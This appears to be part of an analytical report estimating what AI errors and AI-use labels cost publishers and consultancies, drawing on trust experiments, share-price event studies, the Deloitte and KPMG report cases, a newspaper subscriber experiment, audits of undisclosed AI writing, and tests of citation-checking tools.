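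### Why the 10-point penalty may not be an effect of AI

Adena and colleagues write that "beliefs drive behavior", but the experiment only partly supports this. They assigned the pictures and labels at random, so any difference between the four groups in the table must come from the pictures, the labels or chance. But they could not assign beliefs at random, and people who suspect AI may differ in many other ways from people who do not.

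Suppose half of readers are suspicious of the media. They assume every picture is AI-made, and 30% of them sign up for a website's newsletter. The other half assume every picture is real, and 40% of them sign up. A survey would find a 10-point gap between the two groups even if no picture had ever affected anyone's decision to sign up. Proving to the suspicious readers that a photograph was real would not gain the website any subscribers.

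The order of the questions makes this worse. Participants accepted or refused the newsletter before saying whether the picture was AI-generated, so some who refused may have then blamed the picture to explain their choice.

Adena and colleagues try to solve the problem with an instrumental variable, a method that uses only the part of people's beliefs that chance determined. Labeling the AI image made people more likely to think it was AI-made, while crediting the photograph made them less likely to think the photograph was. The two shifts totaled 10 percentage points. If suspicion drives readers away, the groups that the captions made more suspicious should also have wanted the newsletter less.

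The estimated effect on newsletter requests was negative but far too imprecise to rule out no effect. The estimated effect on the outlet's perceived quality was negative and significant, but two problems weaken that result. The captions changed few people's beliefs, which makes this method unreliable. The method also assumes that the captions influenced opinions of the outlet only by changing beliefs about the picture, yet at least one participant drew a much wider conclusion from the label, writing, "I assume the whole article, not just the photo, is AI generated."

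In a simpler comparison, people rated The Conversation significantly lower when it published a labeled AI image than when it published a credited photograph. This is the study's best evidence of harm to the publisher. People were randomly assigned to see one or the other, so their existing suspicion of AI or the media can't explain the difference.

### Trust in the story and trust in the outlet

A publisher can tolerate readers doubting one labeled story if they believe its other stories. Several of the studies measured trust in the story, trust in the outlet, or both separately.

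| Study | Outlet | Effect on story trust | Effect on outlet trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toff and Simon | Invented | No significant change | Fell from 5.9 to 5.5 out of 10 |
| Trusting News, first experiment | Invented | Not reported | Fell slightly for two of three uses of AI |
| Trusting News, second experiment | Swiss Info and USA Today | Not reported | No significant change |
| Prajod and colleagues | Invented | Fell for lifestyle articles with detailed labels | Almost no change |
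| *Are all uses of AI created equal?* | Reuters or a company blog | Much lower for "generated" than "influenced" | No significant difference between wordings |
| Adena and colleagues | The Conversation | Not measured | Lower for a labeled AI image than a credited photograph |

AI labels seem to hurt invented outlets more than real ones, probably because a reader who has never heard of Intelligent Press has little besides the label to judge it by, while most people already have an opinion of Reuters. If so, AI labels are riskier for new publishers than for established ones, although established ones have more reputation to lose if they publish an AI error.

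The Conversation does not fit this pattern. Li and Lu likewise found that AI-generated news images lowered trust in the organization compared with photographs, according to *Unspectacular Feed*. Pictures may be a special case because readers expect a news photograph, unlike a paragraph, to record something that happened in front of a camera. An AI image of a protest does not do that, even if it looks the same. This explanation is a guess, because none of these studies compared labels on text with labels on pictures.

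AI labels do not seem to damage trust much beyond the publisher that uses them. In both of Altay and Gilardi's experiments, people who had seen AI labels trusted the news in general as much as people who had not, and they rated unlabeled headlines the same. Wang and colleagues found no increase in concern about online misinformation. People do hold one AI system's failure against others, but they have no failure to generalize from when they learn only that a publisher uses AI.

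### What readers do after seeing a label

The evidence is less clear on whether labels change what people do. Altay and Gilardi found that perceived accuracy fell significantly in both experiments, but when the label correctly marked every AI headline, the drop in willingness to share was not significant. Adena and colleagues found no average change in newsletter requests. Prajod and colleagues found that subscriptions fell with detailed labels, although trust in the outlet hardly changed.

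People had little at stake even in these choices. The newsletter was free, and the outlet that Prajod and colleagues asked about did not exist. Research outside journalism has the same limitation. In *AI labels changed how consumers judged food images in three experiments* (Nordqvist, 2026), people said they were less likely to buy food advertised with labeled AI images, particularly when the food was expensive, but the researchers did not measure sales.

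Prajod and colleagues let participants spend tokens to see the source of an article. Participants did so for 31% of the unlabeled articles, 42% of those with one-line labels and 46% of those with detailed ones. If labels make readers more likely to look at sources, readers are also more likely to discover invented ones, so a publisher that labels its articles has a stronger reason to check them.

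That would be an important benefit, but this study can't establish it. Participants more often said they had looked at a source because the topic interested them than because they doubted the article. They also believed their tokens were limited and always saw the unlabeled articles first, so they may have saved tokens at the beginning and used them up at the end.

### The argument over labels

Supporters of labels do not usually claim that labels increase trust. *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)*, an article by Trusting News, argues that journalism's codes of ethics call for openness and that "people don't want to be tricked or left in the dark". "The public's confused, they're scared," Lynn Walsh of Trusting News said in WYSU's *People want journalists to say when they use AI* (2026). She thinks journalists should use AI, always disclose it, and ask their audiences how they feel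 about it.

Another argument for labels is that readers can't credit a newsroom for precautions they don't know about. In a talk covered by The Journalist's Resource, Mayer of Trusting News warned journalists that unless they talk about what they do, "it doesn't actually influence public perception."

Staying silent doesn't prevent suspicion either, since nearly half of the people who saw an uncredited photograph in The Conversation thought it was AI-made. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines similar suspicions in reviews of unlabeled books on Amazon. However, it notes that disclosure reduced trust in Schilke and Reimann's experiments whether or not people already suspected AI, so confirming a suspicion seems to do further harm.

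Critics worry that labels make people doubt things that are true. Altay and Gilardi write that labeling "should be approached cautiously", and suggest that platforms label false AI content as false, not just as AI. Wang and colleagues warn that compulsory labels could undermine trust in accurate information, but they think labels are acceptable overall because their wider effects are limited. Toff and Simon point out that publishers that lose trust by disclosing AI use "may therefore have fewer incentives to be so forthcoming".

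Some readers object to any use of AI in news. One of Toff and Simon's participants suggested that news organizations should "pay actual human beings for the work". No label will satisfy these readers, so a publisher that uses AI can keep their trust only by hiding that use and risking exposure.

Altay and Gilardi disagree with Trusting News less than it seems about labels for most other readers. They object mainly to labels without an explanation of what the AI did, which Trusting News recommends including. Both could support labeling an article as written by a journalist, with grammar corrected by AI.

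Articles that AI largely wrote and a person then checked carefully are harder to label, because an honest publisher has to disclose the AI writing, which is the part readers dislike most. Mentioning human review helps, but in the Trusting News research it did not make up for the mention of AI, so even a publisher that checks thoroughly would keep more trust by saying nothing about AI. None of these experiments tested a more specific promise, such as a statement that an editor had opened every source and confirmed every quotation.

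## How much money and audience organizations lose

People may say they trust an organization less and still buy what it sells, so lost income probably matters more than a lower trust rating when an organization decides whether to check its work. In the earlier worked example, a $200 footnote check paid for itself only if exposure would cost the organization more than $50,000. For a $1,000 check, the threshold was $250,000.

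The most precise estimates come from publicly traded companies, because their share prices react to bad news within days. Deloitte and KPMG belong to their partners and have no share price, so the evidence on them comes from refunds and later contracts. For newspapers, the best evidence is an experiment with one paper's subscribers.

### How an event study works

An event study estimates what a piece of news cost a company by comparing its share return with the return expected without the news. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, describe how experts do this for court cases. It takes three steps:

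1. Measure how the company's shares usually move with the market or industry. Suppose a publisher is worth $5 billion, and its shares tend to rise or fall by 1.2% when an index of its industry moves by 1%.
2. Predict the return on the day of the news. If the index rises 0.5% on the day someone exposes an AI error, the publisher's shares should rise 0.6%.
3. Subtract the prediction from what happened. If the shares fall 1.4%, the difference is −2.0%, known as the abnormal return. The news has cost shareholders about $100 million.

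Researchers often add up abnormal returns over several days, then average the totals across many companies because any one company's shares also move for unrelated reasons.

The result includes everything investors expect to follow from the news, such as fines, lawsuits and repairs, as well as lost customers. It therefore tends to overstate the damage to reputation alone.

Event studies also miss small losses. The $250,000 loss that would justify spending $1,000 on a check is 0.005% of the $5 billion publisher's value, far less than its share price moves on an ordinary day. So a study that finds no effect on share prices can't show that checking is a waste of money.

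### Share prices after AI failures

The largest study of this kind on AI, *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. On average, the failures reduced the companies' value. More recent failures reduced it more than older ones, so investors do not seem to have become used to such news.

In the study, accuracy failures did the most damage, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. This is its most relevant result for publishers, because an invented source is an accuracy failure.

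Small firms' shares fell by a larger percentage than large firms' shares, but established names can still have the most to lose because a small percentage of a large company can be a lot of money. A 1% fall costs a $50 billion company $500 million, while a 5% fall costs a $1 billion company $50 million.

In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) found a much larger effect. Five American financial firms lost an average of 21.04% of their value shortly after AI incidents, and the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. The five firms also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flows than firms without AI incidents.

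Five firms are too few to support a general conclusion. If four of them had lost 5% each and the fifth had lost 85%, the average would still be 21%. Bad results or a lawsuit at one firm in the same week could produce most of that average. The bankruptcy finding is also hard to interpret, because firms already in trouble may spend less on testing their software and so have more incidents. The industry's 0.13% loss is so small that unrelated news could easily account for it.

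Most events in both studies were not publishing errors. When a bank's software fails, customers may lose money and demand compensation, but a reader misled by an invented quotation rarely has a claim. Publishers will therefore probably lose less, at least in direct costs.

### A warning from research on cyberattacks

Researchers have studied cyberattacks this way for more than 20 years and still disagree about how much the attacks cost. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) covers 776 incidents at listed American companies between 2012 and 2022. The average company lost $309 million in market value on the day the news came out and $619 million over three days.

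Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues covered the same years in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, using newswire headlines. They also found a loss, averaging 0.89%, which looked highly significant in a standard analysis. But after they corrected for two biases, it was no longer statistically significant.

Two biases make researchers too confident in their results. The first arises because companies that suffer cyber incidents tend to be alike, so their shares often move together. If the shares of ten banks fall on the same day because of news about interest rates, a simple analysis counts one piece of evidence as ten. The second arises because share prices swing more than usual around cyber incidents, so a large fall is less remarkable than it would be in a quiet week.

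Cyber incidents may well be costly on average, since the corrections did not reduce the 0.89% estimate, but the evidence is too noisy to be sure. Some losses were still significant, including an average of 1.3% after data breaches and 5.2% in the health sector.

Companies involved in AI failures are probably similar to one another too, and their shares may rise and fall together on news about AI. With 120 events, and especially with five firms, researchers could easily mistake these movements for the cost of the failures.

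A few very expensive cases can also make an average misleading. Maréchal and colleagues cite Romanosky's analysis of more than 12,000 cyber events, which cost an average of $6 million but a median of only $170,000. If AI errors followed the same pattern, a typical error would cost enough to justify the $200 footnote check in the worked example, but not the $1,000 check. An organization worried about a rare disaster would still have reason to do both.

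Two of Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's findings may also apply to AI errors. Companies lost more when prominent outlets such as CNN and the Financial Times covered the attack, which fits the idea that famous organizations suffer more from exposure. They also lost more from a first attack than from later ones. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali think this is because companies reassure investors by improving their policies after the first attack. Investors may also have lowered their expectations by then. If so, a company caught publishing one AI error would have less to lose from a second, and so less reason to check for errors.

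The evidence on how long the damage lasts is mixed. Maréchal and colleagues cite one study in which companies' shares were still 3.5% below expectations a year after a data breach, and another in which the fall was significant only on the day after the announcement.

### When rivals' shares move too

An event study needs a benchmark that the news did not affect. If an AI error makes investors doubt other publishers too, an industry index used as the benchmark will also fall, and the study will underestimate the loss.

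In the example above, the index rose 0.5% on the day of the exposure. Suppose it would have risen 1% if the error had not also damaged rival publishers. The exposed publisher's predicted rise should then have been 1.2%, not 0.6%. Its true loss would be 2.6%, or $130 million, which is $30 million more than the event study's estimate.

An index that includes a company's rivals overstates the company's loss when those rivals benefit from its bad news. Johannesson and colleagues give the example of the chipmaker Intel, whose shares fell sharply in July 2020 after it announced manufacturing delays, while shares in its competitor AMD rose. Including AMD in the index would have made Intel's expected return too high.

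An event study that compares a publisher's shares with an industry index could find only a small loss from an AI error because the whole industry's shares fell too. This makes it harder to tell who bears the loss. Researchers can remove close rivals from the index or compare the company with the overall market, but news about AI can affect companies in several industries at once. In February 2026, shares in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell after the AI company Anthropic released a tool for legal work, even though none of the three had announced anything.

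### How little a refund costs

Deloitte refunded A$97,587 for its Australian report, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). That is 22% of the A$440,000 fee. The party was criticizing Deloitte, but CFO Dive also quotes the department as saying the refund was over A$97,000, or about US$63,000.

In 2024–25, Deloitte won federal contracts worth A$336.4 million, according to the Australian Department of Finance's *Use of consultants* (2026). The refund was about 0.03% of that. It was an even smaller share of the firm's annual revenue, much of which comes from private clients.

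In the worked example, a loss of US$63,000 would be just enough to justify checking the footnotes and far too little to justify a $1,000 check. Deloitte's total cost was higher than the refund because it also had to correct the report and, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), carry out an internal review. Even so, the refund itself gives a large consultancy no reason to change how it works, though losing future contracts would. Deloitte had won almost A$25 million of contracts from the same department since 2021, and the department would not say whether it would hire the firm again.

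### Whether Deloitte and KPMG lost contracts

Australia's Department of Finance, which oversees government purchasing, raised the matter with Deloitte. By December 2025, it was reviewing Deloitte's place on a list of approved suppliers and asking other departments whether they had concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). Removal from the list would have cost Deloitte far more than the refund.

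The department's figures allow a rough test of whether Deloitte lost business after the press exposed the faulty report in late August. The table compares consultancy contracts from July to December 2025 with half of the total for the previous financial year.

| Supplier | Half of 2024–25 total | July to December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | A$23.6 million | A$11.8 million | −50% |
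| EY | A$19.5 million | A$10.3 million | −47% |
| KPMG | A$16.2 million | A$34.7 million | +114% |
| All suppliers | A$422.9 million | A$366.4 million | −13% |

Deloitte's consultancy contracts fell by half, but EY's fell almost as much. The estimated loss therefore depends almost entirely on the comparison used. Deloitte's contracts would have been worth only about A$0.6 million more if they had changed at the same rate as EY's, and about A$8.6 million more if they had changed at the same rate as all suppliers' contracts.

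The test is also weak for other reasons. Deloitte won only 26 of these contracts in the half-year, so one or two large ones could change the result. Some may date from July and August, before the scandal. Contracts may also cluster at certain times of year, and the government was already trying to spend less on consultants. The value of all its contracts with the four largest accounting firms had fallen by 51% since 2021–22.

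Deloitte's existing work for the Australian government seems to have continued. The Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026) lists large consultancy contracts active in the second half of 2025, including a A$7.5 million Deloitte contract with the defense department and a A$9.1 million one with the Department of Finance. The list records no breaches of the government's code of conduct for suppliers, but it leaves out the contract for the faulty report because it covers only contracts worth at least A$2 million.

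The same government has punished a consultancy far more severely for a different offense. In 2023, it emerged that staff at PwC Australia had shared confidential information without authorization. PwC sold its government consulting business that year and later agreed not to bid for new federal work for more than a year. According to the Australian Department of Finance's *Integrity in procurement* (2025), the terms of the sale also keep PwC out of most government work until November 2028. PwC's federal contracts fell from A$272.3 million in 2022–23 to A$0.3 million in 2024–25, though some of the work went to the business it had sold.

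PwC's case shows that a consultancy can suffer a large and lasting loss when a major client believes the firm has behaved unethically. Officials judged Deloitte less harshly. According to the Greens, the Department of Finance called its conduct "troubling" but would not call it unethical. A firm might expect a harsher response if it hid AI errors or kept publishing them.

Deloitte also continued to win government work elsewhere. In November 2026, its American firm won a $488 million contract from the Federal Aviation Administration (Wilkers, 2026, *Deloitte wins $488M FAA modernization challenge contract*). The agency is moving toward automated workflows and AI. Deloitte's national firms are separate businesses, so the contract is weak evidence about the Australian firm's losses, but it suggests that scandals in Australia and Canada did not make the Deloitte name unacceptable to a large American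 client.

Nobody had paid for the report KPMG withdrew, so the firm risked losing clients' trust rather than having to give a refund. The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* asks how carefully KPMG reviews its paid work if it published this report unchecked, and notes that the firm plans to give all 276,000 staff access to the AI model Claude. The contract figures above end six months before GPTZero exposed the report, so they can't show whether clients were worried.

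Later figures for KPMG's Australian firm would also be hard to interpret, because any contracts it loses may have more to do with whistleblower allegations than with the AI report. The firm's chief executive resigned over the allegations, and the Australian Department of Infrastructure decided to review its KPMG contracts because of them.

### What happened to a newspaper's subscribers

Newsrooms have dismissed or suspended journalists over AI errors, but publishers made those decisions, so they don't show that staff were choosing to leave. To see whether readers leave, a researcher needs a newspaper's subscription records. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) uses such records from Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German daily, but its experiment was about fakes in general, not the newspaper's mistakes.

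In February and March 2025, the newspaper invited its readers to take a short quiz. Of the 17,199 who did, 94% were subscribers. Half, chosen at random, saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which were AI-generated. The other half had to say which countries real news pictures came from. Participants got 28% of the questions right in the AI quiz, compared with 88% in the other quiz.

The AI quiz increased people's worry about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers) and lowered their trust in news, including in Süddeutsche Zeitung, by 0.1. In a July 2026 presentation of the study, Campante and colleagues estimated that the fall in trust was about half as large. On a scale from 0 to 3, the newspaper's rating fell by only 0.02 points from 2.91.

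Yet readers who had taken the AI quiz made 2.5% more daily visits to the newspaper's website over the next three days, among the roughly 6,000 participants the researchers could track there. The increase came mainly from people who already read the newspaper often, and it was no longer statistically significant from the sixth day on.

The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, retention was 1.1% higher among people who had taken the AI quiz. Few subscribers cancel in any five months, so this difference meant about a third fewer cancellations. The result depends on fewer than 40 people who would otherwise have left. Campante and colleagues estimate that the effect was worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper, which employs one of the researchers.

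Readers' answers poorly predicted their behavior. They reported slightly less trust in the newspaper and no change in what they would pay for it, but they visited more often and fewer of them canceled. Experiments that measure only trust may therefore not reliably predict how much money a publisher will lose.

Campante and colleagues explain the result with a model in which readers want accurate information and AI makes every source less reliable. A trustworthy newspaper can limit the damage to its own accuracy, for example by checking pictures before printing them. Readers' trust in the newspaper falls a little, but their trust in the alternatives falls much more, so the newspaper's relative value rises.

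The experiment measures what a trusted name is worth when readers worry about fakes. It does not measure what a newspaper loses by publishing a fake itself, because Süddeutsche Zeitung had done nothing wrong. In the model, a newspaper gains from the spread of fakes only if it is better than others at keeping them out. An AI error gives readers reason to doubt that it is, and those who came to the newspaper to avoid fakes might then leave.

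If an AI error wiped out the whole gain, the newspaper would lose about €456,000 a year, more than enough to justify the $1,000 check in the worked example. But nobody knows whether one error would do that. A publisher that has printed an AI error could learn more from its own records by comparing cancellations among subscribers who saw the correction with cancellations among similar subscribers who did not.

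## Whether organizations respond by checking more or by disclosing less

An organization that worries about AI errors can check its work more carefully. It can also keep quiet about using AI, which avoids the reputational harm of an AI label but does not remove the errors.

### When silence pays

The earlier comparison between disclosing AI use and hiding it also works for money. Let t be what an organization loses by labeling its AI use and e the chance that outsiders reveal the use if it stays silent. Let X be what it then loses for having hidden it, on top of the harm from any error. Silence pays when

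t > e × X

Suppose labeling its reports as AI-assisted would cost a consultancy $10,000 a year in lost business, and exposure of hidden AI use would cost it $100,000. On average, it would lose less money by staying silent if the chance of exposure is below 10% a year.

That chance depends on how carefully the firm checks, because an AI error often reveals that the firm used AI. In the earlier example, 5% of reports contained a serious error and outsiders found a tenth of the published errors. If the firm publishes 40 reports unchecked, outsiders have about an 18% chance of finding at least one error, so the firm should label its reports. If checking catches 80% of errors before publication, the chance falls to about 4%, and the firm should leave its reports unlabeled.

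The table adds the other costs from that example, which were $200 to check each report's footnotes and $200,000 for each error that outsiders find. It assumes that outsiders learn about the AI only through errors.

| Policy | Labels | Checks | Expected loss from errors | Expected loss from hidden AI use | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, don't check | $10,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
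| Label and check | $10,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $0 | $26,000 |
| Stay silent, don't check | $0 | $0 | $40,000 | $18,000 | $58,000 |
| Stay silent and check | $0 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $20,000 |

The cheapest policy is to check everything and not disclose the use of AI. Checking is also worth more to a firm that doesn't disclose than to one that does ($38,000 a year compared with $24,000), because an error would reveal its hidden use of AI as well as its carelessness. Fear of embarrassment could therefore lead to both more checking and less disclosure.

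For a firm that checks its AI output, labeling is cheaper than hiding AI use only if exposure would cost more than about $255,000. Experiments suggest that organizations lose more trust when their AI use is exposed than when they admit it, but nobody has reliably estimated the difference in dollars.

### How rarely newspapers say they used AI

The best evidence of nondisclosure comes from Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025, and ran them through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles, a little over half of them as AI-generated and the rest as a mixture of human and AI writing.

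The researchers then read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. Only seven disclosed any use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 had one that allowed it and two had banned it.

A detector is weak evidence about any single article, but false alarms can't explain such a large total. When Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when almost nobody was using ChatGPT, it flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the 17,059 flagged news articles would be false alarms. A bigger uncertainty is how to count mixed articles. In a sample, a rival detector agreed with Pangram on 98.4% of the articles Pangram labeled human, but on only 78.4% of those it flagged. If the rival was right about all the flagged articles, the share of articles with AI writing would be closer to 7%. The research team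 also included people from the company that makes Pangram, which benefits from showing that its product finds something.

Not all of this silence is meant to conceal AI use. A reporter may use AI without telling the editor, and a newspaper with no AI policy may never have considered what to tell its readers. Some of the mixed articles may also have had only light AI editing, which many newspapers would see no need to mention.

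The audit suggests that many of these newspapers weren't checking either. The researchers looked for false claims in 100 articles that Pangram labeled AI-generated and 100 that it labeled human. They found at least one in 41% of the AI articles and 5% of the human ones. The false claims included invented quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates. Part of the gap may come from the newspapers rather than the AI, since small papers with few editors publish more AI writing.

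An error rate of 41% makes checking worthwhile unless publishers expect to lose almost nothing from errors. Suppose an hour spent checking each article costs $50 and catches 80% of the faulty ones. Checking would then save a publisher money if faulty articles, including those nobody notices, cost it more than about $150 each on average. Newspapers that skip the check are acting as if the cost were lower. They may be right, or they may not know how many errors they publish.

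Business Insider's rules show that a newsroom can also deliberately omit disclosure. *Business Insider and the Bots* (Darcy, 2025) reports that the editor-in-chief, Jamie Heller, sent staff a memo in September 2025 that allowed them to use AI "just like any other tool" for tasks such as research. According to an article from UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, the memo also let journalists draft stories with AI, possibly without telling readers. A separate company-wide policy, published by Talking Biz News, encourages employees to use generative AI and gives them all a business version of ChatGPT.

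Business Insider's choice makes sense if AI labels reduce readers' trust. The UVA Darden article, by marketing professor Luca Cian, describes experiments with more than 4,000 people in which the label "AI-generated" cut trust in a story by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the story was true or false. It also cites a survey in which 92% of people wanted proof that humans had checked AI material, and a newsroom that never mentions AI can't offer that proof.

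### Fear as a reason to avoid AI

Some organizations seem to respond to the risk by using less AI. Russell and colleagues found AI writing in 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000, compared with 9.3% at smaller ones. Rates were below 1% at Hearst and Nash Holdings, which owns the Washington Post, and above 15% at Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, two chains of mostly small papers. According to the study, some owners see AI as a risk to their reputation and others emphasize the savings.

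This fits the theory that established names have the most to lose, but only as indirect evidence. Large newspapers also have more staff and so less need for AI. Surveying owners about which uses of AI they had delayed, and why, would separate fear of embarrassment from other explanations.

Organizations that are cautious about their staff using AI aren't always as cautious about outside writers. In the summer of 2025, the AI detector Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces at the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, but only 0.7% of other articles. Most of the writers of the flagged pieces were occasional contributors, such as politicians and executives, while regular columnists hardly ever used AI.

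In a 2026 reminder, the New York Times barred freelancers from using AI to "create, draft, guide, clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase" their writing, according to Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026). The ban covers a freelancer who uses AI to fix the grammar in an accurate article as well as one who uses it to invent a source, so both have a reason to hide what they did. The Sydney Morning Herald removed an academic's article after she admitted using AI to write it, as Tobitt notes, and other contributors may conclude that it is safer not to admit anything.

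Newsrooms that allow AI usually promise to check it. *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), which the journalism institute Poynter wrote for newsrooms to adapt, makes journalists responsible for everything they publish and says that they "strive to verify" AI-generated material. It makes an exception for chatbots that answer readers without prior human review. Readers can't tell from such a policy how much checking the newsroom does. A contributor from the Danish outlet Zetland told Columbia Journalism Review that detailed rules quickly become outdated, and preferred longer-lasting principles.

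A rule is even less effective if the organization undermines it. In July 2025, a front-page Wisconsin State Journal story about plans for downtown Madison contained a fabricated source and quotations. The newspaper replaced the story, blamed unauthorized AI use and fired the reporter, Audrey Korte. Shreiner reports in *As AI changes the media landscape, how can local news keep pace?* that the newspaper's owner, Lee Enterprises, had installed the AI software on Korte's work computer.

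### When the National Academies stopped to check

In the clearest case of an organization checking to protect its name, nobody has shown that AI was involved. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, planned to release a report on 19 November 2026 about how journals should correct and retract faulty papers. They paused the release after learning that some of its references gave the wrong first names for authors.

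According to the National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report on Maintaining the Reliability* (2026), staff then verified every citation in the report. The faulty references were to real papers that supported the text. The Academies also ran the text through an AI detector, which flagged nothing. They corrected the names, apologized and published the report on 24 November, five days late.

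The detector's result doesn't show whether AI supplied the references, because a detector can't determine where a list of names came from. Wrong names are a common AI error, but people and reference-management software also produce them.

The National Academies require staff to verify all citations before publication, and staff had done so earlier in the year. They then added references in response to peer review, and the errors got through because nobody repeated the check. An organization may therefore follow a good rule once and still publish errors added later.

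The Academies had unusually strong reasons to act. Their reports are valuable mainly because people trust them, and a report on correcting the scientific record would have looked ridiculous with known mistakes in it. The delay was also short. The case shows that fear of embarrassment can make an organization check everything once someone has pointed out a problem, but getting it to check when nobody has complained is much harder.

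Academic conferences have started to check before publication. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* notes that the organizers of ACL 2026, a leading conference on language technology, examined the final versions of accepted papers and found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 of them. The organizers issued a statement on rejecting such papers. Rejecting them protects the conference's name but harms the authors, who now have a stronger reason to check too.

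### Contracts and insurance

Clients can make it more expensive for consultancies to hide their AI use. Under Newfoundland and Labrador's new bidding terms, for instance, a consultancy that does so risks its contract as well as its reputation. Deloitte's contract with the province was worth nearly $1.6 million. In the example above, losing even a fifth of that would make labeling the cheapest policy.

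However, a disclosure clause doesn't require anyone to check the cited sources. A client that wants checking could ask for a record of who confirmed each source and when, and hold back part of the fee until it receives one. It could also check a few sources itself before paying.

Insurance can strengthen or weaken a firm's motive to check. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for claims arising from the use of AI. A firm with such a policy bears the whole cost of a lawsuit over an AI error, so it has more reason to be careful. But if an insurer covers $150,000 of the $200,000 loss in the worked example, the value to the firm of checking a report falls from $800 to $200, which is barely enough to pay for the footnote check. An insurer could avoid this by paying only if the firm can prove it checked the report. No policy can replace clients who no longer trust the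 firm, so the firm always bears part of the loss.

### How careful people miss AI errors

Even an organization that wants to check may do it badly. Five rounds of editing left 26 faulty quotations in Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, which had more than 400 citations. Five days after publication, a New York Times reporter asked for the source of one of the quotations, and two days later the newspaper put the story on its front page.

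Rosenbaum explains in Fortune that early hallucinations were easy to catch because they came with dead links or false identifiers. His editors and proofreaders found those. He thinks the AI later altered some quotations while he used it to refine his language. One of them was a remark attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher that she had never made. An editor who had confirmed a quotation in the first round would have had no reason to suspect that its wording had changed by the fourth. The last version needed its own check, as it did with the Academies' report.

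Rosenbaum had disclosed his AI use in the acknowledgments, but organizers canceled events anyway, and a podcast dropped an interview it had already recorded. One case can't show whether he would have suffered more if he had hidden his AI use, and few readers read the acknowledgments before they buy a book. Still, it is a rare example of disclosure followed by an error, and it gives other authors little reason to expect forgiveness.

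Expertise also offers limited protection. Maxim Topaz, a researcher at Columbia University, led the Lancet study that found fabricated references spreading through biomedical papers. He told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that the idea for the study came from his own mistake. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked every citation because he knew such tools invent sources. A journal editor still questioned one, which turned out to be a fake the chatbot had added.

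Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily catch more errors. GPTZero found 100 hallucinated citations in peer-reviewed papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had accepted in 2025. Submissions to the conference had grown from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, so the organizers had to recruit many more reviewers. But reviewers mostly look at a paper's argument, not its reference list. Authors often don't check their references either. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% copied ready-made reference entries without checking them.

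Recent embarrassment doesn't always make an organization check its work more carefully. Lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, filed a brief that cited fake cases. After they were caught, they filed a corrected version that contained more fake cases, Masnick (2026) reports, even though they knew exactly what to look for and the other side was certain to read the new brief closely.

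These stories can't show how often reviewers fail, because people rarely write about the errors reviewers catch. It is better to plant a known number of errors and count how many a reviewer finds. A newspaper could do this with little effort by adding false quotations to drafts before its editors see them. So far, the clearest results from such tests are for software.

### What software can and can't catch

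Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, built a test from 1,300 excerpts of legal briefs with planted errors. They let OpenAI's GPT-5 search free legal databases and the web before it judged each citation. GPT-5 caught every nonexistent case and 97.1% of citations that attached the wrong name to a real case. It caught 84.0% of passages that misrepresented what a case said and 82.6% of misquotations, but only 18.2% of wrong page numbers. The databases often lack official page numbers, so a better model would not have solved that problem.

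A checker also has to avoid flagging correct references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* tested five free tools on three documents containing 104 references, 33 of them faulty and 71 correct.

| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Good references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
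| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The tools that caught nearly all the faulty references also flagged about half of the good ones, which is too many false alarms for anyone to accuse an author based on the software alone. İlter, whose first estimate fell from 17% to 0.14% after a recheck, still recommends that journals and conferences check references automatically when authors submit papers.

For an organization checking its own work, a false alarm takes only a few minutes to rule out. If RefChecker performed as well on a report with 40 footnotes, it would flag about 20 of them. A person could check those in an hour, which would cut the cost of the check in the worked example from $200 to about $100. Three documents are a small sample, though, and the tools work better on academic references than on the news articles and web pages that consultancies often cite.

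### Whether invented references are becoming rarer

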